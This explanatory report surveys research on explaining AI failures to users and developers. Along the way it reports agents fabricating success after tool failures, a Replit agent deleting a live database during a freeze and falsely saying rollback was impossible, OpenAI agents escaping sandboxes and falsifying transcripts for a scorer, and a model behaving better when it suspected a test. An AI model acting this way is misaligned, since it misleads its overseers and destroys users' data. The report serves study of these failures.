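Researchers had seen explanations mislead people before chatbots became common. As Palod and colleagues recount, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system's recommendations, right or wrong. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, showing people confidence scores brought their trust closer to the system's real reliability but did not improve their decisions, because they could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues made people commit to their own decision before seeing the system's, which reduced over-reliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong AI output.

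Palod and colleagues tested the explanations that come with reasoning models. They recruited high-school graduates online, about 25 for each of five conditions, and showed each participant eight problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry but mostly could not solve such problems. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

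| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. Their results only partly support this. The full reasoning text was an improvement, since it raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 percentage points without changing acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers. Each condition also produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of less than roughly 14 points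 between two conditions could easily be chance. The largest difference in the last column, between the one-sided and two-sided arguments, is only 11 points.

The more solid result is that participants accepted about half of the wrong answers regardless of what they were shown. Their ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide. They found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the reasoning text, even though a second model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterwards. When participants found a reasoning text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly, so a confusing explanation may do more than a clear one to alert users to wrong answers.

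Warren and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 208 people and an easier way of checking. Each participant saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, together with an AI system's verdict and a certainty percentage. One group also received reasons for the verdict, another received reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third received no real explanation. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. They then chose whether to use the system's verdict or do more research.

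Participants followed 73% of the correct predictions and 36% of the wrong ones. They followed 39% of the wrong predictions when given reasons for the verdict, 32% when given reasons for the uncertainty and 36% when given no explanation, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The certainty percentage had a clearer effect. Participants followed 63% of the high-certainty predictions and 47% of the others, even though Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that high certainty accompanied wrong predictions as often as correct ones.

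People who were given explanations also checked the evidence less thoroughly. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Checking less did not lead to measurably more mistakes here, but it would matter if an explanation misrepresented its sources. Nearly everyone opened at least some evidence, probably because they could do so with one click and without leaving the website.

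These participants rejected wrong output more often than those who judged exam answers, and access to evidence is a plausible reason. The experiment cannot confirm this, because all three groups had the evidence and choosing "more research" carried no penalty. Both experiments also required people to judge every answer. Outside the laboratory, users show no visible reaction to most failures in chatbot conversations, so an explanation first has to get someone to examine the output.

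### What agents tell their users after an error

Agents make this harder because the user may never see the error message that the agent saw. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 invented tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. For example, an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. The models could honestly report the problem and suggest a next step, but they could not know what the attachment contained or whether the tests passed.

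When asked simply for an accurate and helpful response, the models claimed an unsupported success in 22.8% of their answers. Adding an instruction to be open about limitations cut this to 9.3%, and a fixed form with four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) cut it to 0.8%. The share of useful answers rose from 75% to 99%, so the models were not simply refusing to help.

A deployer could add the form with little effort and without changing the model. However, much of the problem came from users' pressure. In the first three models tested, false success reached 85% when the request forced a choice between answers, and was near zero when the request was neutral. Zhu and colleagues also did not include tasks in which the tool worked, so the form might make agents too hesitant when nothing is wrong. It can help only with failures that the agent has seen.

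Agents often do not notice their own errors. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents build software in stages and checked each stage with tests that the agents could not see. After a failed stage, the agents failed to notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7% passed the hidden tests. An agent can therefore truthfully report that all tests pass when the program does not work. In other runs, the agent has plenty of evidence of trouble. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 26% of failed coding runs included a made-up success, and that the fabrication began when the agent could no longer recover.

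Users can catch some false reports by checking the agent's log. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent reported that a new version of a program was running and healthy, but the successful health check was for the previous version. Anyone who compared version numbers in the log could have seen this. Few people will check the log for every report, and even a successful objection takes time. When users challenged a false or unsupported claim and the agent admitted it, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking.

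Software can do part of the comparison. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the agent's log. It caught 87% of the claims the researchers had marked as false or unsupported, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60% when simply told to look for unfaithful claims. Each alarm includes the relevant passage from the log, which is far more useful in a complaint than conflicting accounts from the user and the agent.

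### When a system explains its own mistake

After a failure, many people ask the system why it happened. In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though he had declared a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted to running commands without permission, attributed this to panic over empty query results, and called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back, but he tried this and recovered the data.

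The agent's answers contained three kinds of claim, which deserve different amounts of trust. Lemkin could check in the log whether the agent had run the commands. He could also test its claim about the rollback, which was false, and he might have lost the data if he had believed it. Nobody could check its claim that it had panicked. Replit separated the development and live databases, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These repairs had little to do with the agent's state of mind. The flaw that mattered most to the company was that an agent working on a program under development could reach live data, and the agent did not mention this in its apology.

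A language model answers "why did you do that?" as it answers anything else, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. The conversation may include its earlier commands, so it can often describe these accurately, but there is no readable record of the calculations that led to them. The model can still give a believable motive, such as a programmer's panic, because its training text is full of people explaining their mistakes. Palod and colleagues suspect that training on human approval strengthens this tendency by rewarding explanations that satisfy people.

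A chatbot may take its account of a failure from the user's question, even if the failure never happened. The AI Weirdness blog post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes asking ChatGPT to revisit its advice to appoint a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologized, though it had never given that advice. A user with a real complaint may receive an equally fluent apology, so an apology is weak evidence that the chatbot has identified what went wrong. A promise to pass the complaint on is equally weak evidence that anyone will read it.

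Researchers are trying to make models' admissions of error more reliable. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on 385 school-level questions, each of which appeared once with a correct answer and once with a false one. A follow-up question asked whether the previous answer was true, and the models learned to reply honestly in both cases. The correct answers were needed because a model trained only to confess would also admit to errors it had not made. This training teaches a model to admit that an answer was wrong, which could help a user notice a failure, but it does not teach the model to find out why the answer was wrong.

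Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, come closer to a cause. They train a small add-on that makes a model describe a habit it picked up in training, such as giving false answers under one narrow condition. The add-on detected all seven habits they had planted. An earlier method missed some of them and consistently described wrong ones instead. The new method still describes wrong habits, but about half as often. Kutsyk and Zieliński could recognise the wrong descriptions because they knew which habits they had planted. Somebody in Lemkin's position would not know this, and would also need access to the model and its training data.

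### How developers write for patients and nurses

Deployers receive most of their explanations before anything has gone wrong, in instructions, training material and system cards. Developers write these documents from test results, so the documents describe a system's average performance. If a screening tool is right for 95% of patients, it misjudges 50 out of 1,000, but a clinic cannot tell from that figure which ones. The average can also hide a weak spot. If the tool is right for 77% of patients in one particular tenth and 97% of the rest, the total is still 95%. A clinic that serves mainly that tenth needs the 77% figure and clear instructions on what to do with it.

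Deployers may also have to explain decisions to the people affected. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person whose health, safety or fundamental rights suffer because of a high-risk AI system can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation. A deployer that did not build the system, such as a hospital, depends on the developer for the information in that explanation.

Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond SHAP and Anchors*, tested how well developers write explanations for end users. Their 124 participants were graduate students on a course about software engineering and machine learning, many with experience in industry. Each spent about eight hours on explanations for an imaginary phone-based tool that photographs the eye and grades diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. They had to explain both the tool in general and a single diagnosis.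 The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of six policies. Half the participants received one sentence that asked for clear and accessible explanations, and the others received a detailed list as well. Some policies also stated a purpose, either human dignity or good collaboration between people and AI.

Almost all participants (98%) explained the diagnosis with a picture that marked parts of the eye. They usually made the picture with a ready-made software tool and often gave no guidance on how to read it. Most said they were writing for doctors and nurses, and 45% for patients. The researchers judged only 2% of the explanations clear and accessible to people without technical training. They had hoped participants would state plainly what the grade meant, that it might be wrong, and what the patient should do next.

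The detailed policy did not make the explanations clearer, even though it required language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read. The stated purpose made no noticeable difference either. The detailed list did make participants more likely to explain how to report a problem, although most still left this out. Hardly anyone named the organisation responsible for the tool, even though the first sentence of every policy required it. A patient could therefore have received an explanation that included a picture of their retina but didn't tell them where to complain.

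The participants were students with no training in eye disease, whereas a company could have asked nurses for advice. The researchers, not patients, judged whether the explanations were clear. But unlike many working developers, the students had just attended lectures on explaining AI, and they had no commercial reason to hide the tool's weaknesses. Real products can offer even less. One commercial retinopathy system that Abba Omar and colleagues examined reports a yes-or-no result, the input data, an image-quality rating and a disclaimer. The quality rating would alert a nurse to a blurred photograph but not to a wrong result from a sharp one.

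### Working out whether the tool or the model failed

Users without a good explanation sometimes run their own experiments. Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues (2026), in *Bespoke Visual Assistance*, studied five blind and low-vision people who spent up to two months making camera tools for their phones. They described what they wanted in ordinary language, and the coding agent GitHub Copilot wrote the programs, some of which sent pictures to a separate AI model. The five made 37 tools, including ones to find an Uber, sort post and describe hand gestures.

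Makers could not easily tell whether a tool's failure came from the program or the model behind it, because the app showed no boundary between them. Some tried a similar task in ChatGPT. If ChatGPT also failed, they blamed the limits of AI, and if it succeeded, they blamed their tool. One man had made a door finder that could tell whether the hinges were visible but not which way the door opened. He concluded that AI has trouble with left and right and stopped blaming the tool. Another maker, whose Braille reader had produced a made-up translation, found that ChatGPT would not translate Braille at all.

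Trying the same task in ChatGPT is a clever way to locate a cause without access to the code, but it can mislead. The tools often used Google's Gemini, so a success in ChatGPT may mean only that Gemini is worse at the task. The comparison also misses mistakes in how the parts fit together. One participant wanted a tool to describe the position of food on a plate as if on a clock face. Copilot's standing instructions allowed only the upper half of the clock, because they had been written for navigation, where six o'clock is behind the user. In another case, a participant asked for a faster car finder, and Copilot switched to a quicker model that was much less accurate.

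The woman who made the post sorter read the code and found that her instructions about which letters were worth opening had never reached the model. She had also tested the tool on letters whose contents she already knew, so she could notice mistakes without relying on an explanation. All five participants were comfortable with technology and are co-authors of the study, and two were doctoral students in computing or information science. Most users could run the same kind of test, but far fewer could find the missing instruction in the code.

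## Explanations for developers

The woman who made the post sorter found its missing instruction because she could read the code and already knew what the letters said. The developers of an AI system usually have more to work with, since they can rerun a failed task, search thousands of other cases and, if they built the model, examine its internal calculations.

### From a bad output to a cause

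Suppose an engineer has to find out why Codex is deleting home folders. A typical investigation would go like this:

1. Reproduce the failure by giving the agent the same cleanup task on a disposable computer, with the same model and settings.
2. Read the trace to find the command that deleted the folder and the earlier step that redefined $HOME.
3. Group similar failures and look for what they share, such as full access and no sandbox.
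4. Form a hypothesis, for example that the agent uses the name $HOME for a temporary folder and later deletes the real one by mistake.
5. Change one thing, such as adding an instruction never to redefine $HOME.
6. Test again, both on the cleanup task and on ordinary tasks that the change might have made worse.

If the engineer changed the instruction and the permissions together, they would not be able to tell from a good result which change had worked. Even with a single change, one successful run is weak evidence, because an agent can act differently each time. If the agent deletes the wrong folder in 20% of runs and the change did nothing, there is still an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that ten runs will all be clean. With twenty runs, that chance falls to about 1%. For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, the engineer needs about 300 clean runs to get the chance below 5%.

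### Reproducing a failed run

Rerunning a task does not always recreate the conditions in which it failed. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tried to replay 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that includes email and music streaming. They reran the code written by an agent built on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, without calling the model again. A replay counted as faithful if the printed text, changes to the apps' databases and task test results all matched the original on both of two attempts.

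With the recorded settings, 42 of the 71 replays were faithful. When Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 were. Most of the extra mismatches without the reset occurred because the apps chose a random expiry time for each login, and the agent's program sometimes printed text that depended on it. When Liu and Lu ignored the printed text and compared only the databases and test results, 66 replays were faithful without the reset and 70 with it. But a live agent might have reacted to the different text, so a developer who also reruns the model cannot ignore it.

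Two replays of the same run can also look identical but have hidden differences. In one case, Liu and Lu found no difference between two replays, then sent both the same request for a password reset code. Both gave the same reply but stored different codes, neither of them wrong, because their random number generators were in different states. A developer who tries a repair on only one copy could mistake such a difference for an effect of the repair.

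Investigators sometimes cannot query the model whose failure they are trying to explain. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

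The investigators relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts, which the agents had tried to falsify because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skillful falsifications. A trace is stronger evidence if software outside the agent's control records it.

### Finding the step that went wrong

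A full trace contains much more than the agent's messages. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes *TraceElephant*, a collection of 220 failed runs. Software placed between the agents and their models recorded every exchange. Each trace also identifies the component behind each step, such as the planner or the web searcher, and includes the system's instructions, settings and code.

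An error often becomes visible only after the step that caused it. *DeFA* (2026) describes an agent system that retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, used it to compare two rankings at step 16 and gave a wrong count at step 19. The table was correct and step 19 only passed on the result, so the step to fix was the comparison at step 16.

Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If one component invents a fact and a later one is supposed to check facts, they blame the checker for missing it, because until then the system could still have recovered. The rule is sensible, but a developer might prefer to repair the component that invented the fact. Experts also do not always agree on which component or step to blame. When Chen and colleagues' annotators first worked independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step,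 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

Reading hundreds of steps by hand is slow, so developers increasingly ask another AI system to do it. Chen and colleagues tested how often such a system agreed with the experts:

| What the AI system had | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs and the correct answer | 54% | 17% |
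| Full trace, without the correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Full trace and the correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus the ability to rerun the task | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The full trace nearly doubled the share of correctly identified steps, giving developers a large advantage over users who see only the outputs. The AI system still chose the wrong step about two-thirds of the time. The experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stronger ones now exist. *ReCast* (2026) reports newer tests in which GPT-5.6 Luna and two other recent models found the right step in 11–32% of cases when they went through the trace one step at a time. That method was also among the weaker ones in Chen and colleagues' tests, and none of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the best available systems may do considerably better.

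### What people do with an explanation of a trace

A developer can also turn the trace into a readable report. The system in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* sorts a failure into one of five categories, draws a diagram of the agent's steps, describes the cause and recommends fixes. Its designer, Arun Joshi, tested it with ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs, such as product management and design.

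Each participant saw one failure with the raw trace alone, one with the trace and an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one with Joshi's report. They then said what had gone wrong, why, and what would fix it. Two experts rated the proposed fixes.

| Measure | Raw trace | Trace and chatbot | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical participants** | | | |
| Minutes to understand | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
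| Accuracy on the root cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Quality of fix (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| **Non-technical participants** | | | |
| Minutes to understand | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy on the root cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Quality of fix (1–5) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Non-technical participants who had the report identified causes far better than developers who had only the raw trace. If that result holds more widely, a good explanation could let many users diagnose failures they now leave to specialists.

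Ten people per group are enough to detect differences this large if the conditions were otherwise comparable, but they may not have been. Each person saw a different failure in each condition, and Joshi does not say whether he rotated the failures across conditions, so some of the improvement could come from easier cases. The sample is too small to show that the report helped one group more than the other. The gap in accuracy between the groups shrank from 24 points with the raw trace to 13 with the report, but a change of that size could easily be chance.

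The participants' task may also have been easier than a real diagnosis. The report recommended repairs, and the experts noticed that participants drew on them directly, so the scores for fixes partly measure whether participants could repeat a good suggestion. Joshi's classifier put 26 of 32 failures in the right category, but he did not test whether readers noticed when a report was wrong. Participants were much more confident when they had the report, which would be a problem if it was wrong.

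A study at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, gives a better idea of the effects a wrong report can have. Every night, the company runs automated tests on its devices, and engineers search the logs to explain any failures. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 retrieve the logs and write root-cause reports. AI was only the investigator in this study, since the devices being tested were ordinary hardware and software.

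Jansson and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of specialised agents on two real failures, running each 30 times per failure. Six practitioners rated one report from each version for each failure and then discussed them. They preferred the single agent's report for one failure and the team's for the other. The single agent took about 40 seconds and cost about 7 cents per report, compared with 130 seconds and 15 cents for the team. Its conclusions also varied less between runs, though it could have repeated the same mistake each time.

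The practitioners warned that a plausible but wrong cause could keep influencing an investigation even after they had set the report aside. One said that if the agent described part of a log as normal, "then you might not even think about looking there." A wrong report can therefore be worse than no report, because it may steer engineers away from the real evidence.

The practitioners most valued the list of relevant log entries, which gave them somewhere to start even when they rejected the diagnosis. They found the agent's stated confidence hard to interpret, and some considered its reasoning steps unnecessary. Jansson and colleagues recommend presenting each cause as a hypothesis with evidence that engineers can inspect.

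The study involved six people and two failures, which is enough to identify this danger but not to measure how often it occurs. Nobody had independently established the true causes, so the study can't be used to determine how many reports were right. The agents also had no access to source code, which might have helped them rule out some wrong causes. The warning is still credible because it came from practitioners and fits the experiments in which users accepted fluent explanations of wrong answers.

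### Grouping failures and conversations

A trace explains one failure at a time. To find a shared cause, developers need to know which failures belong together. The simplest method is to group cases with the same error message, program version and failed command, much as Microsoft does with Windows crashes. Many AI failures produce no error message, so developers may instead convert a description of each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Software can then measure the similarity of two embeddings, *a* and *b*, with a formula such as

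similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The software groups the descriptions that are close together, and a language model can give each group a name.

Joshi's classifier uses fixed categories instead, which makes failures easy to count but can force a new kind of failure into an old category. It made most of its mistakes on runs with several problems at once. The counts also need careful reading, because more than half of the failures fell into one category, "exceeded iteration limit without progress", and Joshi had deliberately limited some agents to one or two attempts. He also reports planning failures as 43.8% of the total in the text, but his table lists only one in 32.

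Similar failures may have different causes. Anthropic's three bugs in August 2025 all made Claude's answers worse, so a program that grouped users' complaints by wording might have put complaints about all three together. Developers can often separate such cases by comparing the technical conditions of failed and successful runs. Suppose 40 of an agent's 50 accidental deletions occurred with full access turned on, while only 10% of all sessions used that setting. Deletions would be 36 times as common in sessions with full access as in the others: (40 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (10 ÷ 0.9). This would be a strong clue but not proof, because people who turn on full access may also give the agent longer or riskier tasks.

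Developers can also look for patterns in ordinary conversations, including ones that nobody complained about. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the company's researchers study how people use Claude at scale, and the company uses the findings to change the model's behaviour and create new tests. To protect users' privacy, developers can have a model summarise each conversation without names or other identifying details, then group the summaries by their embeddings and discard any group that contains too few people. Staff then see the names and sizes of the remaining groups but not the conversations, which they do see when reviewing flagged chats.

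These protections also hide some failures. Suppose the system discards groups with fewer than 1,000 conversations and analyses 100 million. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will appear about 100 times, so staff will never see it, even if the software groups every case correctly. Summaries also lose details. "The user asked for help with a database" could describe either a success or the case in which the agent silently discarded every database instruction. The method is best suited to finding common problems and deciding where to look more closely.

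### Testing a cause by changing it

A pattern or a suspicious step is still only a hypothesis. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tests such hypotheses by changing one step and running the agent forward from there. In one of his examples, an agent issues a refund that it should not have. The refund command did the harm, but the agent may have made the decision much earlier, for instance when it misread the company's policy. The effect of a step is the difference between two failure rates:

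effect = P(failure with the original step) − P(failure with the changed step)

If the agent wrongly issues the refund in 90% of runs with its original reading of the policy and in 10% with a corrected one, the effect is 80 percentage points. The developer needs many runs to estimate each rate, and Shah's method gives a margin of error for every effect.

Rerunning the agent from an early step also gives every later step a new chance to go right, which can make the early step look more important than it was. Shah's method therefore includes a rule for finding the point at which the agent committed itself to the failure. When several steps interact, the method divides responsibility among them by testing them in different combinations.

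Other tools apply the same idea more strictly. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) replaces an agent's false claims with corrected ones while leaving the earlier steps unchanged. It counts a claim as the cause only if correcting it turns a wrong final answer into a right one. *CausalFlow* (2026) searches for the smallest change that makes a failed run succeed, and reports that it fixed a substantial share of failures in mathematics, programming and web research.

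Even after one run is corrected, the agent may misread the same policy in later runs. The developer still has to change the instructions, tools or training so that the agent reads the policy correctly by itself. The corrected steps can help, since they show the model what it should have done.

Rerunning the system to test an explanation is more informative than asking another model whether the explanation sounds right. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has GPT-5.1 score written causes and proposed fixes from 1 to 10, partly on how well they match human judgements. Other AI judges ranked the models similarly, so the scores are fairly consistent, but only a new run can show whether a proposed fix works.

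### Tracing a behaviour to training data

If changing the instructions does not help, the cause may lie in what the model learned. Developers can search the training data for examples that resemble the failure, or estimate how much each example contributed to it. A standard estimate, the *influence function*, asks how the model's loss on a particular output would change if a training example *z* had slightly more weight. The loss, *L*, is low when the model considers the output likely. For a failed output *f*, the influence is

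influence of z on f = −∇L(f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇*L* describes how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, or internal settings, and *H* describes how those changes interact across the training data. A large negative result means that more training on *z* would make the failed output more likely, so *z* may have contributed to the failure. For a model with a billion parameters, *H* would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so developers use approximations. To test whether particular data caused the failure, they can train a copy of the model without that data and see whether the behaviour disappears, but this is expensive.

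Researchers have used this kind of search on a real flaw in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in other languages. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they found the training data responsible by using a tool that turns the model's internal activity into text. A user could easily have noticed the wrong language but could not have found that data. Even a developer may not find the cause this way, because harmful examples may be very rare, or the behaviour may not come from any particular set of examples.

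### Does interpretability find real faults?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Many older methods instead treat the model as a closed box and estimate how each input affects its output. Two popular ones are LIME, which uses a simpler model to imitate the original, and SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the inputs.

Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, tested whether the explanation tools SHAP and LIME help people find mistakes. He altered the data behind a model that predicts Californian house prices. He replaced the median income in a quarter of the records for expensive areas and swapped the labels for longitude and number of households. Of 21 participants, only two found one of these faults with SHAP, and only one did with LIME. Yet participants generally felt they understood the model and found the explanations plausible.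 Two-thirds were computer science students, so professionals might do better, and neither tool was built for debugging. But the mistakes were not especially subtle, and Weber suspects that experienced users mainly use such tools to confirm what they already believe.

Newer methods read a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that it calculates while processing text. The simplest is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recognise one thing in an activation, *h*:

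p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training sets a probe's weights *w* and constant *b* so that its output *p* is high when the thing it should detect is present. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is chasing a high score instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a financial interest in this result. A probe is more useful for noticing a known kind of failure than for explaining a new one, because someone has to choose in advance what it should detect.

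Other tools do not need a single target. The *Jacobian lens* estimates how small changes to an activation would affect the model's output, averages this over many texts, and uses the result to list the concepts the model is representing. Some texts give noisy results that spoil the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that learns to discard much of this noise.

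A *natural language autoencoder*, the tool behind the Opus 4.6 finding, produces whole sentences. It uses two modified copies of the model. One, the verbaliser *V*, turns an activation into text, and the other, the reconstructor *R*, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training makes the distance between the original and the reconstruction as small as possible:

distance = |h − R(V(h))|

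If the text describing an activation leaves out something important, the activation reconstructed from it should be less accurate, but a good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that training does not directly reward faithful or even understandable text, though they found the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

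Anthropic tested the autoencoder in an *auditing game*. Researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motivation that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor had to find the single motivation behind them. With the autoencoder but without the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, even though it started with the information that a hidden motivation existed.

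The autoencoder can also be wrong. In one case, it attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. A developer can catch that kind of mistake by checking the text, but a false description of the model's reasoning is harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. Describing each activation also takes hundreds of words or word fragments, so the method requires too much computation to use on every step of a long trace.

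Changing activations provides stronger evidence than reading them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model did not misbehave in any of 100 tempting scenarios but said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. As Henry recounts, researchers then suppressed activations linked to this suspicion. With some settings, the model misbehaved in up to 8–9% of cases, while random changes of the same kind had no such effect. The suspicion therefore probably made the model look safer in tests than it would be in use. Even with the suspicion suppressed, the model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so in about 11% of cases.

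Interpretability can also show that a repair has only hidden a flaw. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, then check the result by asking questions it should no longer answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined individual neurons, the small units that contribute to a model's activations, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who only repeated the original questions would have thought the repair had worked. Looking at neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. However, single neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for that purpose.

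These results suggest that interpretability can help developers find unknown faults. It has helped find a real language bug and a real weakness in a safety test, but in several of the other successes, researchers had planted the faults themselves. The published cases also leave out investigations in which the tools found nothing, so they can't be used to estimate how often the tools would work on an unknown fault.

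*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift in Anthropic's priorities from trying to explain neural networks completely to monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use monitors that read activations directly.

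### What developers still have to learn from users

All these tools depend on someone knowing that an output was wrong. Even with the full trace, the AI system in Chen and colleagues' tests found the right step less often when it did not know the correct answer. Ordinary requests usually don't come with correct answers, as the test tasks did, and often only the user knows what a good result would have been. For example, the user who asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop wanted to keep 15 years of family photographs. An agent's log can show which folder the agent deleted, but not that the user wanted to keep that folder or had no other copy.

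Local knowledge is often missing from the trace too. When the captioning system labeled mosques as churches, its developer could have examined the activations for "church" and still not known that the buildings were mosques. A hospital may use an old scanner or treat patients who differ from those in the developer's tests, and the image the model receives may not show either fact. A developer with enough similar cases might notice that one hospital's results are unusual, but the hospital's staff may already know why.

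The trace also normally ends when the agent stops, while the harm may continue. In the PocketOS case, the agent's log could show the request that erased the database, but not the 30 hours in which car-rental businesses went without their booking records. A wrong medical answer may look the same in the developer's records whether the patient ignored it or stopped taking a medicine because of it.

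## Reasons to report a failure and reasons not to

A patient who stops taking a medicine because of a chatbot's bad advice knows something that may never appear in the developer's records. Whether the developer finds out depends partly on whether the patient thinks reporting it is worth the trouble. Deployers, developers and developers' employees also have to decide what to do about failures they know of, and each has different things to gain and lose.

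### When a report is worth a user's time

A user who considers only their own costs and benefits will report a failure if

p × b + r > c

Here *p* is the chance that the report leads to a fix, *b* is the fix's value to the user, *r* is any reward for reporting, and *c* is the cost of reporting, such as the time it takes. Suppose *p* is 1%, *b* is $20, there is no reward, and the report takes $5 worth of time. The expected benefit is only 20 cents, so the user stays silent. But if the fix would be worth $1 to each of a million users, the report has an expected social value of $10,000, or 2,000 times its cost.

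The company could pay users a little over $4.80 per report, much as bug bounties reward people who find security flaws, but payments would also attract worthless reports. Or it could make reporting easier. A thumbs-down might take only 10 cents' worth of effort, less than the 20-cent benefit, but it also gives the company very little information. If that lowers the chance of a fix to 0.1%, the expected benefit falls to 2 cents and the user is again better off doing nothing.

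Fixes also tend to come too late for the person who reports the failure. OpenAI's patch to Codex did not restore the files that users had already lost, and it could help those users only if they kept using Codex.

Many users are less selfish than the inequality assumes. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, of whom 152 had sent OpenAI written comments through the product. Their most common main motive was to contribute to the development of AI. Only 11% had heard back from the company.

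### How often users report and what stops them

A user who types "that's wrong" has told the chatbot but has not asked the company to look into it. Estimates of how often users give this kind of feedback depend heavily on what counts as feedback. *WildFeedback* (2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of the longer conversations in WildChat, the collection that Potts and Sudhof also used, and dissatisfaction in about 9%. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) used a different method and found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 such conversations. Neither figure measures how many people contacted the company.

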